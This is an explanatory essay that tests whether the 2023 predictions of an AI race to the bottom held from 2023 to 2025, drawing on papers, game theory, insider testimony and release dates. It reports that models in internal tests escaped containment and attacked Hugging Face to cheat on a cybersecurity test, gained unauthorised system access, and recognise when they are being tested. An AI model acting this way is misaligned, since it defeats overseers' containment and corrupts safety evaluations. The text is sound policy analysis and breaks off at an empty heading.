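# Did frontier AI competition from 2023 to 2025 follow the predicted race?

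## What was predicted in 2023 and how it can be checked

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Frontier AI competition is the rivalry among the companies that build these models and among the states that host those companies. The rivalry became public on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard, and in April merged its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, released its model Claude in March. Meta gave researchers the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of its Llama models, and Elon Musk started xAI that summer. In China, Baidu,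 Alibaba and the newly founded DeepSeek also built models.

Within months of ChatGPT's release, several widely read texts warned of race dynamics, in which each developer moves faster or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to. The more pessimistic texts predicted a race to the bottom, in which developers keep lowering their safety standards in response to one another. Some in the industry hoped instead for a race to the top, in which one developer's higher standard leads others to raise theirs.

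### The argument of June 2023

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave the fullest statement of the prediction. It lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, careless organisations and AI systems that escape control. A race can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm, because each party's sensible responses to its rivals combine to create the danger.

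Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with the market, where companies often try to have the first product rather than the safest. They cite recent events at Microsoft. At the launch of the new Bing, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", and within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. They also cite cases from older industries. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing, competing with Airbus, did not test a new flight-control system enough, and 346 people died in two crashes.

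Cases like these show that competition can have this effect, but not how often it does. The same paper has a chapter on disasters that happened with little competitive pressure, including the Challenger shuttle and Chernobyl disasters. A safety failure at an AI company is therefore not evidence of a race by itself.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how one company's haste could spread to others. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one of them moves money from safety to speed, its expected place in the ranking rises and its rivals' places fall, so each rival has a reason to do the same. This can continue until winning is barely worth the effort. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early but don't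 behave this way, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability law and market forces have raised the lowest standard a company can get away with. Their analysis assumes that being first carries a real advantage. They admit this may not hold for AI, and in many industries the companies that arrive later do better.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argued in June 2023 that rigorous procedures take time, so a company that follows them risks losing to one that does not. Even companies that want to take care are therefore likely to be "swept along". They cite the two best-known cases, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise the capital it needed to compete with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which later accepted that it had to sell products.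 The argument implies that a careful company will either fall behind or conform, and that it cannot keep its rules and prosper.

In this scenario, companies still attempt safety measures, but they put more emphasis on capabilities, and the measures may turn out to be insufficient. This prediction is hard to test because it is consistent with both a long list of published safety policies and none at all. The test should be whether companies keep to their safety measures when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

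The military half of the argument is similar. AI speeds up fighting, and faster fighting makes AI more necessary, until events move too fast for commanders to follow and they leave the decisions to machines. If several states let their systems retaliate automatically, a false alarm could start a war before anyone steps in. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms reacted to one another's trades and stocks lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes. They also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. In their fictional example, military leaders keep stressing the importance of human control but phase it out because they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

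The last argument concerns states. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who believe that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, and that going without them carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. If the weapons remove the danger of defeat, any leader who considers extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat will take the gamble (0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9). The rival reasons the same way, so neither side gains much of an advantage, and two independent risks of 10 percent make a combined risk of 19 percent. There is some precedent for leaders living with such odds. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument,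 that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to lag behind a rival.

Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, in which choices that are rational for each party leave all of them worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that failing to solve it would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Their forecast describes what happens if nobody intervenes, but they thought the problem could be solved. They proposed safety regulation that holds every developer to a common standard, international agreements with verification and enforcement, human control of nuclear launches, and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI through a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

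### The evolutionary version

One of the three had made a broader case in March. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often perform better and spread, even though nobody set out to spread lawbreaking. Hendrycks held that competition had already been eroding safety. Engineers could inspect the rules inside Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas the language models of 2023 had abilities that their makers discovered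 only after release. That history is weak evidence for a race to the bottom in the ordinary sense, because researchers moved to less transparent methods largely because those methods worked, and a less transparent system does not imply shorter safety tests. Selection over many generations of AI systems is also close to untestable in three years. The argument does apply to companies in one respect, which is that responsible behavior by some developers is not enough if the others' products spread faster.

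### A public letter and two of the competitors

A week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the worry to a mass audience. Its signatories described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". They asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend that time writing shared, independently audited safety protocols. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, which addressed each laboratory's fear of being the only one to stop. If the laboratories did not pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not want to end AI research or withdraw products already on the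 market, so the letter asked for less than many people thought.

No pause followed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop, and that a "race to the bottom" kept their executives from doing so. He may have been right, but executives who thought a pause unnecessary would also have carried on, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is correct.

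OpenAI itself wrote about racing in its *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card (some companies say "model card") is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. It gave this danger as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. That work included safety testing, which looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour in a model and checks its safeguards before release.

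OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how the timing, publicity and marketing of the launch would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch. OpenAI called its approach experimental and noted that a quiet launch achieves little when a new capability is easy for the public to use. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the additional delay. The card also quotes a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can do.

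Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, warns that rapid progress may set off competitive races and lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. The company reported that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Anthropic showed real restraint and gave up a possible head start on ChatGPT, but rivals' releases helped determine when that restraint ended. The reasoning resembles what companies later called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as models already available. As that baseline becomes riskier, a company can release more without adding to the risk.

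In the same text, Anthropic announced a plan to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. Such plans grew into safety frameworks, published policies in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. A framework may contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if required safeguards are not ready.

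### Two games that look alike

Whether an agreement could slow such a race depends on what each company would do if it could trust the others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives payoff tables for two different answers. The tables were meant for states, but they apply equally well to two companies that must choose between testing a model fully and rushing its release. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

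In the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, hurrying always pays.

| | B tests fully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 3 by testing fully and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by testing fully and 2 by hurrying. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and so does B, so they both hurry and get 2 each. They would have gotten 3 each if both had tested fully.

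In the second, the assurance game (also called the stag hunt), care pays if the rival is careful too.

| | B tests fully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A hurries | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to test fully if B does (5 against 3) and to hurry if B does (1 against 0). The outcome is stable if both are careful or both hurry, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 5*p* to A and hurrying is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should be careful whenever *p* is above one third. The same calculation for the first table gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach, so care is never the better choice there, however much A trusts B.

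Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give three factual arguments for replacing the first table with the second. A lead may not bring lasting dominance, so hurrying alone is worth less (4 becomes 3). A race also endangers its winner, so hurrying together is worth less (2 becomes 1). Cooperation has benefits of its own, so being careful together is worth more (3 becomes 5). These changes match three of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues list as favourable to cooperation. The other two are trust between developers and a small loss for a company that is careful when its rivals are not.

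In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes nothing because each side gains by breaking it, and inspection alone only reveals the breach, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of between 1 and 2 points for hurrying turns the first table into an assurance game, where a promise that each side can verify may be enough. A penalty above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Companies' behavior can also help show which game they are in. Lowering standards after a rival has done so fits either game. Lowering them while rivals visibly keep theirs is what the prisoner's dilemma predicts, and raising them to match a rival's fits the assurance game better.

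Real companies compete repeatedly, so fear of retaliation in the next round can keep both sides careful even when each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress weakens this effect because few rounds may be left.

The companies may also not see a race as a problem for themselves. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option in a single round do better than two who both choose the safe one. Their race becomes a dilemma only when the risk that builds up over many rounds is large enough to outweigh that gain. Where the harm falls mainly on outsiders, companies may have no reason to make an agreement with each other, in which case government has to provide the remedy.

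### Eight statements to check

The first five statements below come from Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. The sixth and seventh describe what a prisoner's dilemma would produce, and the eighth concerns the cause of what the other seven describe.

1. Companies will release frontier models faster and test them for less time. Shorter gaps between releases support this only if testing shrinks as well, because more staff or better tools can speed up releases on their own. OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 offer a rough baseline. Testing that stays as long and as thorough for more capable models would count against it.

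2. Careful developers will fall behind or loosen their rules. It would count in favour if a company dropped a costly precaution and pointed to its rivals, or kept the precaution and lost customers and investors. A company that kept such a precaution and still grew would be a counterexample.

3. Safety measures will exist but fall short. The number of published frameworks is no test of this. Better evidence would be a company that releases a model before the safeguards in its own framework are ready, removes a pause commitment, or adds a competitor clause, a provision that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Against it would count a company that holds back a model at real cost to itself, or requirements that tighten as capabilities grow.

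4. Militaries will hand decisions to AI. Contracts between AI companies and defence ministries are at most a first sign, since a ministry can use a language model to summarise paperwork. The strong version needs evidence that people have given up the final say over targets or retaliation. Companies that refuse military work and go on refusing, or binding rules on human control, would weigh on the other side.

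5. States will accept a shared danger rather than fall behind. A government that drops or delays a safety rule and names a foreign rival as the reason fits the prediction. A government that slows its own companies while the rival does not slow down contradicts it.

6. Promises to governments will give way once they become expensive. The promises in question include early access to models for safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Broken promises that carry no penalty would support the statement. Promises that companies keep under commercial pressure, with no law behind them, would undermine it.

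7. Rival companies will not hold back together. The failure of the pause letter is an early point in favour. Shared standards that cost the participants something, or a joint delay, would be points against. So would a company that copies a rival's stricter rule.

8. Competition will be the reason. Cheaper computing, a change of government or a sincere belief that the models are less dangerous than feared could each produce some of the changes above. The case for competition is strong where a company loosens a rule soon after a rival's move, or gives the rival as its reason in its own documents. It is weak where the same loosening happens with no rival close behind.

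### Limits of the test

None of the 2023 texts gives a date by which standards should have fallen, or a probability that they would. Three years without a catastrophe therefore don't refute the forecasts, and a modest decline in testing would neither confirm nor refute the full argument. The forecasts were also conditional, so if governments had regulated and standards had held, Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly have replied that governments had followed their advice.

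A second difficulty is that the Bing launch and Schillace's email came before the June paper, where they served as evidence. Finding a race in 2023 therefore only repeats what the forecasters had already described, so the test has to be whether the race continued or grew from there.

The answer also depends on how "race" is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that there was not yet a race to AGI. They pointed to modest government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers who still moved between laboratories and countries, and the many frontier models whose weights anyone could download. But they count something as a race only if actors are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others. A company can cut a month of testing because a competitor is about to launch without coming close to meeting that definition.

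## Three readings of what happened

Close observers disagree about how competition affected these companies. Several former employees and some current ones describe the race that Hendrycks and colleagues predicted. Anthropic's leaders and some commentators who trust markets believe that competition gives companies good reasons to make their models safer. Several researchers object to the word "race" because they think it misdescribes what companies and states were doing and may push them into racing.

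### The race came as predicted

Much of the testimony for this view comes from people who resigned. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023, OpenAI promised his Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power. He left in May 2024, writing publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his reasons the same week. OpenAI dissolved the team after he and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had gone. In October, according to The Next Web, it also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies.

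Leike's statement is valuable because he made it during the years in question and had led the work he described. But he blamed products and did not mention rivals. A company with a hit product and no competitors might also have neglected its safety teams. He then joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, so he evidently did not think competing made good safety work impossible.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gives his explanation of why people who fear the technology keep building it. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake,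 and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He told TIME, in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and felt the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

This is very close to the 2023 prediction that careful companies would be "swept along". As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) summarises his view, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He gave up his Anthropic shares to say so, leaving two months before they would have vested. But in the interview where he disclosed this, for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the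 company* (2026), he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, only that he feared it would. He had worked there for only four months, so his testimony is good evidence of how people at Anthropic thought about rivals but weak evidence that the company had compromised safety in any particular way.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Their statements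 matter because people who quit are a skewed sample, and Hubinger and Marks still had jobs to lose.

Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, made the argument without blaming any one person or company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. In his view, better leaders would not solve the problem. His former colleagues felt they could either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and perhaps take part in enormous harm. He added that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk prosecution under antitrust law.

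David Robinson is in some ways the best placed of these witnesses, because when he resigned in October 2026 he had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, including nearly all of the period from 2023 to 2025. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026) reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, which describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection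 that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems do. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants, with several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. In the same week, Constantin reports, it had shelved the launch of a new model that failed OpenAI's own safety tests. According to the 2023 argument, competition will drive out this kind of costly restraint, but OpenAI's decision came after a summer of embarrassing incidents and intense public attention.

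Those incidents influence all the testimony from 2026. During internal tests, OpenAI's models had broken out of the systems meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models had also gained access to real computer systems without permission. People who resign after such events naturally see the earlier years as leading up to them. Their accounts may be right, but of the four resignation statements, only Leike's predates the incidents.

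Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, is an outside critic who has never worked on any of these companies' safety teams. His essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) appeared on 8 October. Employees often stay because they believe they can do more good inside. Bengio respects that reason but thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, since they sometimes conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the arguments that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that each American company must get there first because only it will behave morally. In his view, no company or country is ready to build such systems safely, so it makes little difference who comes first. Bengio has an interest in persuading employees to leave, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that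 aims to build safer AI, and was asking readers to join that effort. Employees could also agree with his criticisms but doubt his advice, because a company that loses its most safety-minded staff may become less careful.

### Competition left safety intact or improved it

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence their rivals by competing with them. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained how this "race to the top" should work. When a company adopts a safer practice, people notice, and some researchers prefer to work there because of it. Competitors then copy the practice so as not to look worse. The original company loses its advantage and has to find a new one, but by then the whole industry has adopted the safer practice. His example was interpretability, research into what goes on inside a model. Anthropic pursued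 it for years without commercial benefit, and other companies later built up their own teams.

Amodei's race-to-the-top theory depends on outsiders being able to see a safety practice and on rivals being able to adopt it without losing much business. Publishing a safety policy or hiring an interpretability team meets both conditions. Holding back a finished model for three months is much harder to copy, because competitors take the customers in the meantime. Race-to-the-top pressure should therefore spread precautions quickly when they lose a company little business, and slowly or not at all when they lose it a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect much the same, so only the precautions that lose a lot of business can separate Amodei's theory from theirs.

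Coxon's description of his colleagues is awkward for Anthropic. A successful race to the top would have made its rivals more responsible, yet he found that people at Anthropic justified their speed by the belief that nobody else would act responsibly. Critics also point to what the founders did before they left OpenAI. Karen Hao's history of the company, *Empire of AI* (2025), describes how Amodei pushed for GPT-3 to be as large as possible. He reasoned that OpenAI should build the model fast and then delay its release, so that the lead would give it time to work on safety. But GPT-3 also led researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere to put more into large language models. Rivals learned about capabilities from an effort to lead responsibly, and in this case capabilities spread at least as easily as good habits.

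A more ordinary reason to expect safety from competition is that customers want products they can trust. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She compared the company's openness about its models' failures to a carmaker's publishing crash tests to show buyers what it has fixed. Banks and hospitals have reason to prefer a model that doesn't invent facts or leak records. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, known for its caution, became the market leader, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programs after serious accidents.

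The comparison with cars works as long as the harm is visible and falls on people who can sue, complain or buy from someone else. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some people expect civil or criminal liability to push AI companies toward safety, much as Askell and colleagues thought it did for drug companies. But a customer who gets good answers from a chatbot learns nothing about whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. The need for customers' trust gives companies a strong reason to prevent failures their customers experience, but a much weaker one to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt others. Mills also describes a financial pressure against safety, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations and needed a steady supply of better models to justify them.

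Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, reverses the 2023 prediction in his essay *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026). He responds to an audience member who told him after a University of Chicago panel that competition might lead companies to skimp on testing. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models also gave companies a powerful incentive to build better tools for finding and correcting bad behavior.

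His main example is Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic built and made freely available in October 2025. One AI system, the auditor, holds realistic multi-turn conversations with the model under test to try to bring out deception, flattery, sabotage, help with misuse and other unwanted behavior. A second system, the judge, reads and scores each conversation. In the tool's first public trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several companies, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results.

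Before such tools existed, people had to read transcripts and argue about what they showed. With Petri, developers can change something in training, rerun the audit and see within hours whether the score improved. Leike, by then in charge of alignment at Anthropic, called it the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number that engineers can improve step by step. Rinehart reports that as models became more capable over 2025, misalignment scores fell at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI. He does not say how large the declines were. Leike, the best-known witness against OpenAI in 2024, had become a leading witness for progress, arguing in a post that alignment is unsolved but increasingly looks solvable. Both of his positions can be right, since one company may neglect safety while the field's methods improve.

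The man in Chicago asked Rinehart whether companies would test less, but Rinehart's evidence answers a somewhat different question. It shows that models behaved better in one kind of test. A company can shorten its safety testing and still sell a better-behaved model, because training techniques have improved or because automated audits do in a day what used to take a month. It can also test for just as long and release a more dangerous model.

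A falling score would not by itself show a race to the top, either. Google and OpenAI may have improved because Anthropic did, or because all three were using similar methods and selling to similar customers. xAI is a problem for anyone who relies on the market, because it stayed in business with worse scores. Whatever pressure led the others to improve did not work on every developer, and one careless developer may be enough to cause the outcome that Hendrycks feared.

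Nolan adds, and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic concede, that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions more often, but the consequences can be worse when they don't. In a hypothetical case, if a new model misbehaved half as often as the last one but did three times as much damage each time, its test scores would look better even though the expected damage would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

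A more basic objection is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Coxon called this "just a daily fact" of working with them, and Robinson warned that such models might behave differently once they are in use. A model that suspects a test may behave just as well when it believes nobody is watching, but its score can't show whether it does. Scores would fall even if the only change were that models got better at recognising audits. Coxon and Robinson made these remarks in the autumn of 2026, so they cast doubt on the 2025 trend without showing that it was false.

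Rinehart borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies find out what is safe largely by trying things, and that the ability to recover from errors serves them better than attempts to foresee every danger. Each correction produces knowledge that makes the next one easier. Rinehart accepts that there is no guarantee this process of trial and correction will keep up with much more capable models. Robinson rejected this way of working six months later, after watching it from inside for years. Their disagreement is about the size of the errors. Trial and error works well if the company and everyone affected survive each mistake and can learn from it. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation plan so carefully because some mistakes leave nobody able to learn from them.

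### "Race" misdescribes what happened

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* in TIME in May 2023. In an ordinary arms race, the side that gets ahead wins. She argued that with AI, the winner might be the AI itself, in which case hurrying could make everybody lose. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than his neighbour, who might be about to go. Describing this as a race omits the danger that the ice will break.

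Grace's argument is about what developers should do, given the danger. She made it when ChatGPT was six months old, so it isn't evidence of what they did afterwards. Developers may well race even if they shouldn't, just as people on thin ice may run. Coxon's account of Anthropic fits this picture almost exactly, since employees there believed that they had to get there first because others would be less careful. Critics of the race framing can therefore agree with those who resigned about how companies behaved, but disagree with the companies' belief that they had no better choice.

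A second objection is that a race needs a finish line, and nobody agrees on where this one is. Companies define artificial general intelligence in different ways, and no single test would show that one of them had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects depend on how fast people, firms and institutions learn to use it. They expect that to take decades, so on their account no company would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind by reaching a particular threshold.

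Being first may also bring little lasting advantage. Methods spread quickly through published papers, departing employees and models anyone can download, so rivals catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor think a country's ability to use AI throughout its economy matters more than a brief lead in building it. If they are right, leaders who accept a large risk to come first are doing so for an advantage they won't be able to keep.

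This is a good reason not to race, but it does not show that nobody did. Companies can hurry for prizes much smaller than permanent dominance, such as a large contract, a round of investment or a few months at the top of the rankings. Leads that disappear quickly may even make them hurry more, because they have to keep winning those leads back. The claim that there is no finish line also became harder to defend in 2026, when people inside the companies spoke openly of aiming for AI that improves itself. Benton and others feared that progress would then speed up beyond anyone's control. People who expect that speed-up have a finish line to race towards, whether or not they are right.

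The most troubling possibility is that talk of a race helps to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race was dangerous even if no race was under way, because it discourages cooperation and makes caution look like weakness. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the idea that the United States and China are racing for decisive power through advanced AI. He found that the American rhetoric went well beyond the evidence about China's aims and could bring about the contest it describes.

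The assurance game in the previous section shows how this could happen. In that game, company A should test fully whenever it thinks the chance that company B will do so is above one third. If A puts the chance at 50 percent, testing fully is worth 2.5 to A and hurrying is worth 2, so A tests. If A then hears for a year that B will do anything to win, and lowers its estimate to 30 percent, testing is worth 1.5 and hurrying 1.6, so A hurries. B has not changed, but it can see A hurrying and now has a reason to hurry as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same talk would not change A's choice.

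There are signs of this in the testimony. Coxon told Axios of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Bengio wrote of "the race they believe themselves to be in". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he complained that companies had no convincing technical answer to the dangers they admitted and instead offered the excuse that they were locked in a race. An executive who would like to go faster anyway can use the idea of a race to present that decision as a necessity.

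But a race that began with exaggerated fears is still a race once companies act on them, for example when two rivals cut their tests. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest where talk of a race came first and the supposed rival was doing something else. That is more plausible between the United States and China than between OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold similar products to the same customers and hired each other's researchers.

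### Where the readings part

All three accounts can explain much of the public record, in which companies published safety policies, released better models and complained about their rivals. It is easier to judge between the accounts in cases where a precaution put a company at a competitive disadvantage. If companies kept long tests and strict pause commitments while rivals took their customers, that supports Amodei's theory and is something Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect. If the only measures that lasted were those that did little harm to business, Marks and Benton have described the industry correctly.

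A related dispute is over which companies' conduct should count. Rinehart looks at the leading companies and finds most of them improving. For someone worried about catastrophe, the least careful company capable of causing one matters more, so xAI is the important case rather than a minor exception.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly without rivals. Leike and Robinson described haste there, but a company may also rush to satisfy investors or because its leaders think the risks are small.

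Finally, the critics of the word "race" need evidence about whether governments and companies started to speak of a contest for dominance before or after their rivals were contesting it. For the United States and China, answering this requires looking at what each government was funding and building, as well as what its leaders said about the other.

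## Whether models were released faster and tested for less time

Hendrycks and colleagues expected competition to make companies release models sooner and test them less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did release models more often in 2025 than in 2023, according to public launch dates. The amount of testing matters more for safety, and most of the evidence about it concerns OpenAI, whose employees talked to journalists and whose outside testers published reports.

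### Launches from March 2023 to December 2025

The table lists the models that each company presented at launch as its best so far, either overall or for a major use such as coding or reasoning. It leaves out small, cheap models and models made only for programming. Each date is the day the company first let outsiders use the model, even as a preview.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
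| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (6 November) | Claude (14 March), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 November) | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September) | Claude 3 (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June), upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 February), Gemini 2.0 (11 December) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |

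The three companies made seven such launches between March and December 2023, seven in 2024 and thirteen in 2025. The next table gives the average number of days between each company's launches, counting each gap in the year it ended. OpenAI's figure for 2024, for example, averages the 189 days from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and the 122 days from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

| Average gap in days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
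|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 237 | 156 | 91 |
| Anthropic | 126 | 112 | 80 |
| Google | 210 | 186 | 114 |

OpenAI's average time between launches fell by more than 60 percent in two years, and Anthropic's fell by more than a third. But these averages are based on few launches, and two borderline entries change them considerably. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 kept its predecessor's name, and Google offered Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model. Without those two, the 2025 averages would be 104 days for Anthropic and 171 for Google, and Anthropic would hardly have sped up since 2024. Only OpenAI's acceleration doesn't depend on whether such models are counted.

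### Why launches became more frequent

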